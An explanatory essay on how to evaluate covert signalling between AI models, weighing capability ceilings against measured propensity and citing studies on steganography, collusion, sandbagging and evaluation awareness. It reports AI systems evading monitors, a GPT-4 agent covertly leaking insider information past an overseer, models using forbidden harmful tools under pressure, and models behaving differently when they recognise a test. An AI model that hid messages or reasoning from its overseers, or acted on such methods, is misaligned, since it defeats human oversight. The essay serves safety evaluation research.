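# Capability versus propensity in evaluations of covert signalling between AI models

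## What covert signalling is and what a test of it measures

Covert signalling is the passing of information between AI models in a form meant to go unnoticed by an observer who can read their messages. It matters to AI safety because developers now build systems in which several language models hand work to one another. One simple safeguard is to have a person or another model read the messages, but this is much less useful if an innocent-looking message can carry hidden information that the reader misses.

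Most of the evidence on covert signalling comes from tests in which researchers tell a model to signal and score how well it does. A good score is evidence of capability. Anyone deciding whether a system is safe to use will also want to know its propensity, which is how often it would signal without being told to.

A recent test shows the gap between capability and propensity. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) gave one model, the sender, two words, told it which was the target, and had it write a description of each. The receiver, a separate copy of the same model with no shared memory, read both descriptions and had to name the target. In a stricter version, the sender also had to hide what it was doing, and a third model flagged any description that openly gave away the answer. Each pair of words came up twice, with the target switched, and counted as a success only if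 the receiver was right both times. Guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 91.67% of 300 pairs, with every flagged attempt counted as a failure.

Two copies of this model can pass a secret of this kind past this inspector without a code from the researchers. The experiment does not test whether they ever would while summarising documents or writing software for a customer. Shirnin and Kudelya note that both players knew the rules of the game and that the receiver's whole task was to find the target, so the results are not evidence about ordinary deployments in which nobody sets a goal of coordinating.

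### Terms

Steganography is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (2008) gives the usual test of success, which is that an unauthorised observer cannot tell a text with a hidden message from one without. Encryption keeps the observer from reading a message but does not hide that there is one.

Collusion is coordination between AI agents that breaks the rules their designer set. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "secret collusion" only for collusion through steganography. Agents can also collude openly. A test of covert signalling is not by itself a test of collusion, because a model that hides a word at an evaluator's request breaks no rule.

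A capability is what a model can do when it is trying, under the best conditions an evaluator can arrange. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion. Evaluators observe only performance and have to infer competence from it. Repeated success is good evidence of competence, but failure is much weaker evidence of its absence, since a competent model can fail because of a badly written prompt or a tight limit on answer length.

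Propensity here means how often a model does something when it has the opportunity and nobody has told it to. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it would do. To separate the two, it gave models a choice between a safe tool and a harmful tool that would finish the task equally well, so that the choice could not reflect a lack of skill. A comparable test of signalling would let two models finish a job equally well with open or covert messages, and count how often they chose covert ones.

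Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities more broadly, as systematic tendencies in behaviour, and distinguish them from capabilities mathematically. In their model, more of a capability never lowers the chance of success at a task, whereas too little or too much of a tendency such as risk aversion can lower it. They predicted behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. Redwood Research, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, associates capabilities with skills but offers no precise way of telling them from propensities. It settles for a practical definition, in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

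Testing under that definition depends heavily on elicitation, which is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists careful prompts, access to tools, and generating many answers to keep the best. Another method is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. An evaluator who skips elicitation may underestimate what later users can get the model to do.

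Elicitation can also fail because the model deliberately underperforms on the evaluation, which is called sandbagging. Here too, the early evidence depends on what researchers told the model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the study that introduced the term, in which researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers wherever a right one might supply dangerous information. In another study, the model did worse after learning that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The second result is closer to showing a propensity, because the researchers gave the model a reason to underperform and left it to act on that reason.

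### The formal condition for a working channel

Motwani and colleagues state what it takes for a covert channel to work. Write *m* for the secret and *m̂* for the receiver's estimate of it. The channel works if

I(*m*; *m̂*) > 0

while an observer who reads every message cannot detect the transmission. Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

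I(*m*; *m̂*) = H(*m*) − H(*m* | *m̂*)

H(*m*) is the uncertainty about the secret before the receiver's answer is known, and H(*m* | *m̂*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the secret is one of eight equally likely words, H(*m*) is three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to single out one word in eight. A receiver that is always right removes all three bits, while one whose answers are unrelated to the secret removes none.

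The game with two words shows why both halves of the condition are needed. When Shirnin and Kudelya dropped the demand for concealment, five of their seven models succeeded on more than 90% of pairs, often because the sender stated which description was the target. These messages conveyed the information without hiding it.

The second half is harder to pin down. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a standard in 1998, which *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates. Let C be the probability distribution of ordinary messages and S the distribution of messages that contain a secret. The system is ε-secure against an observer who only reads if

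KL(C, S) < ε

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. At a divergence of zero the two kinds of message are statistically identical, and no observer, however clever, can do better than guess. Later work by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn asked for less: it is enough if an observer with a realistic amount of computing power cannot tell the two apart.

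Both standards require a known distribution of ordinary messages, but there may be no such distribution for language models. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can feasibly know this distribution when a model hides its reasoning. They propose instead to measure how much more useful a message is to an agent that can decode it than to one that cannot, which they call the steganographic gap.

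Experimenters usually take a simpler approach and choose a particular observer. In the two-word game, the observer was GPT-4o-mini, a small model instructed to act as a naive reader and flag only obvious giveaways. Evading it is a much weaker result than meeting Cachin's standard, and Shirnin and Kudelya warn against treating their filtered score as a definitive measure of concealment. Researchers who claim that signalling went undetected should name the observer.

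The formal condition does not depend on who opened the channel or why. Two models can meet it by following an evaluator's instructions or by starting to signal on their own.

### From ability to use

For covert signalling to happen in a working system, several things have to go right on the same occasion:

1. The sender can put the secret into an ordinary-looking message.
2. The receiver can get it out again.
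3. Both settle on the same code.
4. The observer misses it.
5. At least one of them starts.

For the third item, Motwani and colleagues say the two sides must agree, without discussing it, on the set of possible secrets and on how to encode and decode them. If something both already know picks out a single code, they can begin at once. Otherwise they may have to rely on a focal point, a choice that two parties who cannot confer both settle on because it stands out. One might expect two copies of the same model to find the same things salient, and GPT-4 matched a copy of itself about half the time when choosing a whole number.

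A standard test supplies the fifth item by instruction, and often the third as well. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, collected 7,200 messages from three models under six encoding rules, and always gave both the sender and the receiver the rule. Their test therefore measured whether the sender could apply the rule and whether the receiver could reverse it. Shirnin and Kudelya set a more demanding test by letting the models choose the code, but they too told the sender to signal, and they told the receiver to look for a signal. In ordinary use, a receiver has some other job to do and would first have to notice that there was a signal.

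Some researchers have tried to test models without telling them to hide information. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* distinguishes steganography on request from scenarios where hidden reasoning is likely but nobody has prompted it.

The rate of successful covert signalling in use is the probability that a model attempts it multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds. A test that instructs the model to signal sets the first probability to one and estimates the second. If that estimate is 0.9, the rate in use could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, depending on how often the model attempts to signal without instructions, which the test did not measure. This range also assumes that attempts succeed about as often without instructions as with them.

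### What a score establishes

For example, a test might have 50 rounds. In each round, the evaluator draws one of eight words at random and tells the sender to pass it on covertly. The receiver knows the eight words and names one. A receiver that only guesses will be right 12.5% of the time on average, or about six times in 50. Suppose the receiver in this test is right 20 times.

Luck is not a plausible explanation. Guessing produces 11 or more correct answers in about 4% of such tests, and 20 or more in about one test in a million. The best estimate of the receiver's success rate is 40%, although with only 50 rounds the true figure could reasonably lie anywhere between about 28% and 54%. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, turns the 40% into a minimum for the mutual information:

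I(*m*; *m̂*) ≥ 3 − 0.971 − 0.6 × log₂ 7 ≈ 0.345 bits

The 0.971 is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given answer is right, and the last term accounts for the seven other words that could be correct when the answer is wrong. If the estimate is sound, each message conveys at least a third of a bit out of a possible three, which meets the first half of the formal condition.

All of this assumes that the evaluator drew the words at random. If the same word had been the target in 20 of the 50 rounds, a receiver that named it every time would have scored 20 without any signal. Shirnin and Kudelya switched the target within each pair to rule out such habits as an explanation.

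The score also doesn't show whether the sender or the receiver caused the 30 failures. If the receiver recovered a share *r* of the secrets and guessed at the rest, then *r* + (1 − *r*)/8 = 0.4, which makes *r* about 31%. Perhaps the sender hid the word properly every time and the receiver could read fewer than a third of the messages. The same 20 correct answers would also result if the sender hid it properly in fewer than a third of the rounds and the receiver read all of those messages. Tailor and colleagues found this ambiguity in practice, since a checking program could reconstruct the secret from 168 of their messages where the receiver had failed to.

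Correct answers also need careful interpretation. Tailor and colleagues took messages that the receiver had read correctly and altered them so that the hidden secret differed by one character. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the original secret in 44 of 58 cases and gave the altered one in only four. When they replaced the whole secret, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. The receiver was evidently using the text, but not following it letter by letter. It may have been correcting what looked like an error, and a count of correct answers cannot show how much they depended on such corrections.

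A still weaker result is that the receiver merely reacts to the messages. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested whether models playing repeated games changed their decisions with the numbers they received. When the senders had instructions to signal, 29 of 69 tests found a link. When the researchers replaced the numbers with random noise, 3 of 61 did, as expected from a 5% false-alarm rate. The study treats such a link only as a precondition for communication on the receiver's side. A receiver can respond to a number without learning what the sender meant by it.

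Getting 20 correct answers in 50 doesn't show whether an observer could detect the secrets. To test that, the evaluator would have to show an observer a mixture of messages with and without secrets and see whether it could tell them apart.

The 50 rounds also don't show whether the models would start signalling on their own, because every round began with an instruction to signal. To learn that, the evaluator would have to run rounds in which the models had the opportunity and some reason to signal but were not told to. Even if 50 such rounds produced no signalling, and the evaluator could be sure of having missed none, the true rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 6%.

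## The case for judging safety by the most a model can do

A developer may be unable to find out how often its models would signal without instructions. On one view, this does not matter if the models could do no harm by signalling even when trying their hardest.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) turned this view into a rule of thumb based only on capability. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable of causing extreme harm, assuming that people misuse it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

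To apply it, an evaluator needs a ceiling, the upper bound on risk that Redwood Research expects a capability evaluation to produce.

### How a test produces a ceiling

Redwood describes four steps: choosing a measure of risk, building a proxy task, eliciting the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolating from the result to the deployment.

Redwood's example of a measure is the number of backdoors, or hidden ways into a program, that a model inserts into a company's code each month. For covert signalling, it could be the number of hidden messages that reach another model each week without the monitor flagging them. The steganographic gap that Anwar and colleagues propose is another candidate. A count of messages is easy to understand, but a hidden "yes" and a hidden password each count as one message, so an evaluator may prefer to count bits.

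The evaluator cannot observe the deployment in advance, so a proxy task stands in for it. The proxy can resemble the real task, as the two-word game does, or consist of the easier parts of that task. Motwani and colleagues used both approaches with GPT-4. Two copies of the model settled on the same simple code about 56% of the time and on the same complex one about 16%. In a fuller test, about 26% of the time, a sender and receiver coordinated without the overseer noticing.

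Testing the parts of a task separately can overstate what a model can do, because a model that manages each part may still fail at the whole. For an evaluator who wants an upper limit on a model's ability, this is a safer error than understating it. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that models readily learned to hide a piece of information they were given, and to reason in a format that people could not read. The models had much more trouble with steganographic reasoning, which combines the two by working through a problem inside text that appears to be about something else.

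To elicit the most a model can do, Schulz and colleagues gave models instructions and examples, rewarded them for success, and fine-tuned them on correct answers. They treat the fine-tuning results as the upper bound because fine-tuning shows a model what to do, whereas a model learning from rewards must first find the right behaviour itself. Even with fine-tuning, models needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps to learn steganographic reasoning as to learn to hide given information, and in several cases they never learned to do such reasoning. The researchers left Anthropic's Claude models out of most of their prompting tests because those models often refused to take part, and scoring refusals as failures would have made the upper bound too low. Redwood suggests prompting a "helpful-only" version of a model, whose training discourages refusals.

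The last step is extrapolation. Suppose two models will exchange 20,000 messages a week, and the evaluator has good reason to think that at most 0.5% of attempts to signal succeed. Write N for the number of messages, q for the share of them in which the sender attempts to signal, and p for the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successes is

N × q × p ≤ N × p ≤ 20,000 × 0.005 = 100

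because q cannot be more than one. If each success conveys three bits, as in the eight-word test, the models can pass at most 300 bits a week on average, or about 37 characters of text at eight bits each. This is too little for a long document but enough for a password. Whether a ceiling counts as low therefore depends on the harm in question.

If failed attempts were the only evidence, the evaluator would also need about 600 fully elicited attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that the success rate is at most 0.5%. That limit would carry over to deployment only if conditions there were no more favourable to signalling than in the test.

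### Bounding the user and bounding the model

One of the two purposes of elicitation is to estimate the most that a person could get out of a model by prompting it, training it further or giving it tools. Redwood calls this human-bounding elicitation. A group of people called a red team plays the part of the real attackers, and the evaluator judges whether it is a good substitute by comparing the two groups' labour and skill. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. In covert signalling, the attacker might be an employee who wants to get data past a company's monitor.

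Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave if something in deployment brings out behaviour that would not otherwise appear. The evaluator replaces the untrusted model with one that should be at least as dangerous, such as a version trained to do its best at the harmful task.

An experiment by Motwani and colleagues shows why evaluators should look for the most a model can do. They gave a GPT-4 agent inside information about companies, told it not to share the information, and had a user ask it for investment advice. The agent refused to reveal the information until the researchers gave it knowledge that it shared with the user and that the overseer seemed to lack. It then passed the information on covertly. An evaluator who had tested the agent only without the shared knowledge would have recorded only refusals. The recipient was a person,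 not another model, but the same lesson applies to testing for covert signalling between models.

Generalisation-bounding elicitation matters more for covert signalling because the main worry is that models would signal on their own. A red team that represents human attackers does not address this worry. Comparing labour and skill also helps little when the possible attacker is the model. Redwood suggests that models that are less capable than people overall may still be superhuman at finding signals for collusion. Steganography takes many forms, and people may be unable to guess which ones a model is best at.

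### Why inability is stronger evidence than good conduct

The inequality above holds for every value of q, so a model that cannot signal is safe in this respect however often it would try to. A test of the model's behaviour estimates q under the conditions of the test. That estimate applies to deployment only if the model behaves the same way there.

Shevlane and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well outside it. The model may have behaved well because the test gave it no real opportunity to misbehave. An AI agent's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent the shutdown. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also behave well on purpose.

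A lack of ability is more durable than a lack of propensity, since a model cannot gain a missing skill at will. It can gain one through further training or better tools, but the developer will usually know about these changes and can repeat the test. Redwood recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of periods with fixed conditions, and running a new evaluation when the conditions change. This only works while the model stays on the developer's servers. Anyone can modify a model once its weights (the numbers that make it up) are public, and Redwood doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the whole research community.

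*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm, however people modify or use it, from the claim that it could cause serious harm but is under restrictions. Only the second claim requires a developer to show that nobody will remove the restrictions or steal the model's weights, so a developer who can establish a ceiling on what the system can do has less to prove. However, one piece of support offered for the first claim is that training makes the system refuse harmful requests. Refusal is a propensity, and Redwood notes that developers can remove it with very few training examples, so it cannot support a claim about every possible modification.

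A model's inability to do something can also make other safeguards more trustworthy. Many developers rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Schulz and colleagues point out that if a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning, and that reasoning does not appear, a developer can infer that the model is not doing the task. The inference fails if the model can hide its reasoning in text about something else. Evidence that it cannot do this therefore supports the monitoring, and the developer does not have to establish the model's goals.

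### Where the argument is weak

A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so the evaluator also needs to argue that better elicitation or more cooperation from the model would not have raised it.

Schulz and colleagues are unusually explicit about this further argument. Their models had direct instructions, easy hidden problems and detailed feedback. These conditions are unrealistic, but they make success more likely, so they do not undermine the results as a ceiling on what the models can do. The true ceiling could still be higher for two reasons. There may be easier ways of hiding information that the researchers did not think of. They also used their strongest methods mainly on smaller models and tested the most advanced ones only by prompting. This second gap is serious because, within each setting, the more capable model learned steganographic reasoning and the less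 capable one did not.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the objection that comparing an AI with skilled people may understate the risk, because the AI may use strategies with no human counterpart. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

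Even an accurate upper limit on what a model can do is reassuring only while that limit is low. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's limited abilities that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk of collusion, though they called for continued testing because abilities were rising quickly. Their conclusion is now out of date for simple signalling. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in the two-word game is not low, although it comes from a different test with a weak observer and so is not directly comparable. Schulz and colleagues also found that a fairly small model learned to hide information it was given almost perfectly within about a hundred steps of reward-based training.

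In most settings, even the most capable models are still poor at steganographic reasoning. *NEST* (2026) found that the most advanced models could not yet do it reliably. Later that year, Schulz and colleagues mostly agreed, with one exception. When the visible task was a repetitive packing puzzle that made hiding information especially convenient, GPT-5.5 solved the hidden problem 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning. None of the other eight models in that test succeeded. Schulz and colleagues warn that the records of real AI agents have some of the features that made the puzzle convenient. A developer would therefore need to check what kind of text an agent writes before assuming that the poor results from the other tasks apply to it.

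The most a model can do in a test also depends on the tools it has. GPT-4 could not do one standard kind of encryption by itself, but Motwani and colleagues found that it could encrypt with its code interpreter, a tool for running programs. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models with and without such tools, and note that a model might later use other models as tools, including ones that did not exist at the time of the test.

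The choice of partner can matter even more. Tailor and colleagues gave three receivers the same 158 messages, each containing a secret that a checking program could reconstruct. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of the secrets, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. An evaluator who had used only Claude Haiku 4.5 might have concluded that the messages conveyed almost nothing. Gemini had written 153 of the messages, so part of its advantage may have come from reading its own work. On another set of 72 messages, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from five correct answers to 57 when the researchers explained how to extract the secret. A ceiling measured with a weak receiver could therefore prove too low once that receiver gets better instructions.

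Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing unintended aims has drawn the same criticism. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) credits the argument with avoiding the harder problem of proving that the model's aims are acceptable. But the reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also the memory and tools around it. They also wanted to know what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument, since developers are working to improve many of the abilities that the model is supposed to lack, such as awareness of its situation, which a useful model needs to some degree.

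A high score does not show whether the model would ever use the ability, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge of their own results. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for assessments of propensity as well as capability. Many skills that would help a model signal covertly, such as close control over wording, are also useful for ordinary work. If developers treated ability alone as making a model unsafe, they would have to reject many models that might never signal.

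### What a high ceiling is still good for

Supporters of the view can reply that a model's high maximum capability is a reason for safeguards and need not rule out using the model. Shevlane and colleagues would allow developers to deploy a highly capable model if they had very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that it would behave as intended. Regulation can work similarly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code must sort risks into tiers with built-in safety margins and take corrective action if a risk is unacceptable.

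An evaluator can also measure the most that models can do with the system's safeguards in place. Suppose that fully elicited models get 90% of their hidden messages past a cheap monitor and 2% past a more expensive one. The developer can then tell how much the better monitor helps in the worst case without knowing how often the models would try. The same method can show whether it helps to remove a tool or to separate two models that read each other's messages unusually well. If the safeguards work, the argument for safety depends less on the claim that the model is incapable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* makes this point about its own list of objections, many of which would defeat an argument from inability alone but do less to weaken one that also relies on safeguards.

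This reply works best when safeguards have few drawbacks. A better monitor costs money and slows the system down, and removing tools makes the models less useful. Judged only by the most they can do, two equally capable models need the same precautions, even if one would signal covertly at every opportunity and the other never would. And if no practical safeguard limits what a model can do enough, the rule that Shevlane and colleagues propose requires assurance about how the model will behave, which measuring its ability cannot provide.

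## The case for judging safety by what a model tends to do

The most direct way to find out how a model will behave is to give it chances to misbehave and count how often it takes them. Sehwag and colleagues recommend doing this even with models that cannot yet cause the harm in question. Such a model may gain the ability later and may already tend to misuse it. They compare this with how people judge the risk another person poses, by considering that person's intentions as well as their abilities.

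For covert signalling, the tendency corresponds to q, the share of messages in which a model attempts to signal. A developer who could show that q is tiny might need far fewer precautions to use a capable model.

### PropensityBench

PropensityBench, which appeared in November 2025, has 979 scenarios. In each one, a model has a job in a simulated workplace, a task to finish and several tools, one of which is harmful. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission. The tools have no real effects, so a model can choose to launch a cyberattack even if it doesn't know how to carry one out.

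The instructions tell the model that either a safe tool or a harmful one would finish the task. They forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message citing a fault elsewhere in the system. The model can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool.

Meanwhile, the researchers pressure the model with up to twelve messages, each more pressing than the last, from increasingly senior people. Each scenario has six versions, in which the messages are about a deadline, financial losses, shrinking computing resources, threats to replace the model, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. Sehwag and colleagues call the last version "evaluation awareness", but it concerns how closely anyone is watching, not whether the model recognises a test. Running every scenario in all six versions makes 5,874 tasks.

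A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four domains. Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models, including these six:

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, harmful tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
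| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looked nearly as safe as o3, but under pressure it was one of the worst. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name also greatly changed how most models behaved, even though the instructions still identified the tool and described the damage. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models correctly answered no in more than 99% of scenarios on average.

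A single use of the harmful tool counts, even in a task that lasts 156 turns, so the score is not a rate of misbehaviour per action. If the model gives up, it receives the next message and the task continues. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the pressure levels, more than any other model, and still used the harmful tool in nearly half of the tasks. The score measures how often a model eventually gives in when the permitted route is blocked, which may be much more often than it would misbehave in ordinary work.

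To apply such scores to a deployment, an evaluator would have to know how common each condition is there. If a share w of tasks put Gemini 2.0 Flash under the test's full pressure and the rest put it under none, its overall rate would be

(1 − w) × 3.7% + w × 77.8%

This comes to 4.4% if one task in a hundred involves pressure, and 18.5% if one in five does.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a public leaderboard of general ability. They found a correlation of about 0.10 and concluded that general capability is largely decoupled from propensity. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the more capable models were slightly safer or slightly less safe, but the link is weak either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the highest-rated models, had the worst score under pressure, so a high rating does not guarantee good behaviour. Twelve models are too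 few to show that capability and propensity are unrelated, because a correlation of 0.10 in a sample of this size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. General ability is also different from skill at a particular harmful act, so the result does not show whether models that are better at signalling are more inclined to do it.

None of the four domains is about signalling. The closest match is a category of 25 self-proliferation scenarios called "Undesirable Coordination", whose definition mentions covert communication. But a model in these scenarios only decides whether to use a tool. It does not have to write a message with a hidden meaning, and no second model reads one. The effect of renaming a tool suggests that an evaluator who adapted the design to signalling should word the options carefully, since a model might avoid an option labelled "covert" but choose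 the same option under another name.

### A scale for tendencies

A percentage from one benchmark depends heavily on the scenarios in it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wanted a measure of propensity that would carry over to other tasks. They started from item response theory, a branch of statistics that educational testers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. One of its standard models gives the chance of a right answer as

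P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and more ability always raises it.

For a propensity, θ stands for the strength of a tendency. Each question has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ in place of a single difficulty:

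P = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The chance of success is now low if the tendency is too weak or too strong. The plot of this chance against θ is a hill, with a band of suitable values in the middle. The factor A sets the peak of every hill to one. The researchers also increase a for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success close to 50% at each limit. If there is no upper limit, the last term becomes one and the formula reduces to the ordinary model of ability.

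One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These offers are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the 50% chance of $30 is the best. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. On a scale of risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With the parameter *a* at its starting value of 1, a model at −1, the middle of the band, always picks the best offer. A model at 1 picks it about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4% of the time.

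The curve gives the chance of doing well at a task, not the chance of misbehaving. An evaluator estimating q this way would need tasks whose outcome depended on whether the model chose to signal. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied four other traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each trait and had GPT-4.1 set the limits for every question from written guidelines.

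They then gave twelve models instructions that pushed them towards one end of each scale or the other. The measured tendency usually shifted as instructed, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in most cases. This is good evidence that the scales detect changes in behaviour, but a model that acts cautiously on instruction is not showing a propensity of its own. The runs without such instructions are more relevant to propensity, and in those Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks, while several other models were close to neutral.

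Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that knowing about propensities slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. They scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, adding propensities to capabilities typically raised the score by 0.02 or 0.03. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the prediction method and 0.0015, which could easily be chance, when it was not. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and in interactions with others. Covert signalling is one such setting, but they have not yet tested settings of this kind.

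### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator gives a pair of models 3,000 opportunities to signal and finds no case of it. If the true rate is q per trial, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.001

If no covert signalling appears in a set of trials, the upper limit on its rate is, as a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials. For 3,000 trials, that is about 0.1% per trial, which allows 10,000 cases in ten million similar interactions. The true number might be zero, but 3,000 trials cannot show that. To lower the limit to one expected case in ten million interactions, an evaluator would need about 30 million trials without covert signalling.

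At a rate of 0.1%, a plan that needs ten successful signals in a row would almost never work if the attempts were independent. But copies of a model share weights, so a situation that leads one copy to signal may also lead any other copy that meets it to signal.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the deployment. A perfect record on all 5,874 tasks in PropensityBench would give a limit of about 0.05% if each task were independent. If the six versions of every scenario always came out the same way, there would be only 979 independent trials, and the limit would be 0.3%. If models signal only in a situation the evaluator never thought of, no number of trials without that situation will reveal the behaviour.

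Pressure can help evaluators by making rare behaviour more common. If two models signalled under pressure without being told to, the evaluator would know that the tendency exists, though not how often it appears in normal use. A case of unrequested communication in a working system shows that the rate is above zero, but estimating the rate also requires counting the opportunities for such communication.

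### Models that recognise the test

A clean record is weaker evidence of how models tend to behave if they knew they were being tested. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and it led Anthropic not to report the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025 from a suite of extreme scenarios. The suite was meant to show whether a model would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic explains that the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, in all three kinds of scenario. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the test many times without writing so, and did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation of that kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown similar awareness.

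The problem persists in newer models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document from 2026, describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. Anwar and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model, as evidence that awareness of being tested is increasing. Earlier research on openly available models found that larger models were better at recognising tests, so the problem may grow as models improve.

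If the models recognised the test 90% of the time and never signalled when they did, only about 300 of the 3,000 trials would be informative. The upper limit on the signalling rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, or 100,000 cases in ten million interactions. If they recognised the test every time, the lack of signalling would be no evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes a scenario for a game may break a rule it would follow in real work. This could explain some of the high scores in PropensityBench, so they are better evidence that models can give in under pressure than of how often they would do so in real work.

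An evaluator cannot correct for awareness without knowing how common it is, and counting a model's written remarks misses every case in which it recognises the test silently. Researchers can instead look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites another researcher's warning that these signs may partly reflect the format of the prompt, and it recommends using several measures together. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies silent recognition using a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can test ways of finding it.

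### Counting signals that nobody can read

PropensityBench records every tool a model uses, so evaluators can see whether it chose the harmful one. Covert signals leave no such record. If evaluators would notice only one signal in ten, 3,000 trials with no detected signals put the upper limit on the signalling rate at 1%, not 0.1%. If the models also recognised nine tests in ten and didn't signal in those, the limit rises to about 10%, or a million cases in ten million interactions.

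Looking for suspicious messages is not enough. Anwar and colleagues point out that a message with hidden content can look normal, while strange wording can be a harmless result of training. Their measure, the steganographic gap, compares how much a message helps the intended partner, who knows the code, with how much it helps an outsider of similar ability who does not.

To measure this, the evaluator sets both readers a task and scores them with and without the message. If I is the improvement that the message brings, then

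gap = I(partner) − I(outsider)

and dividing it by I(partner) gives the share of the benefit that only the partner gets. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to use private codewords while keeping track of a series of coin flips. Seeing the messages raised the partner's accuracy by 52 percentage points. An outsider that knew some of the codewords gained 37 points, so the gap was 15 points, or 29% of the partner's benefit. For an outsider with no training in the codewords, the figure was 92%, and for an exact copy of the partner it was close to zero.

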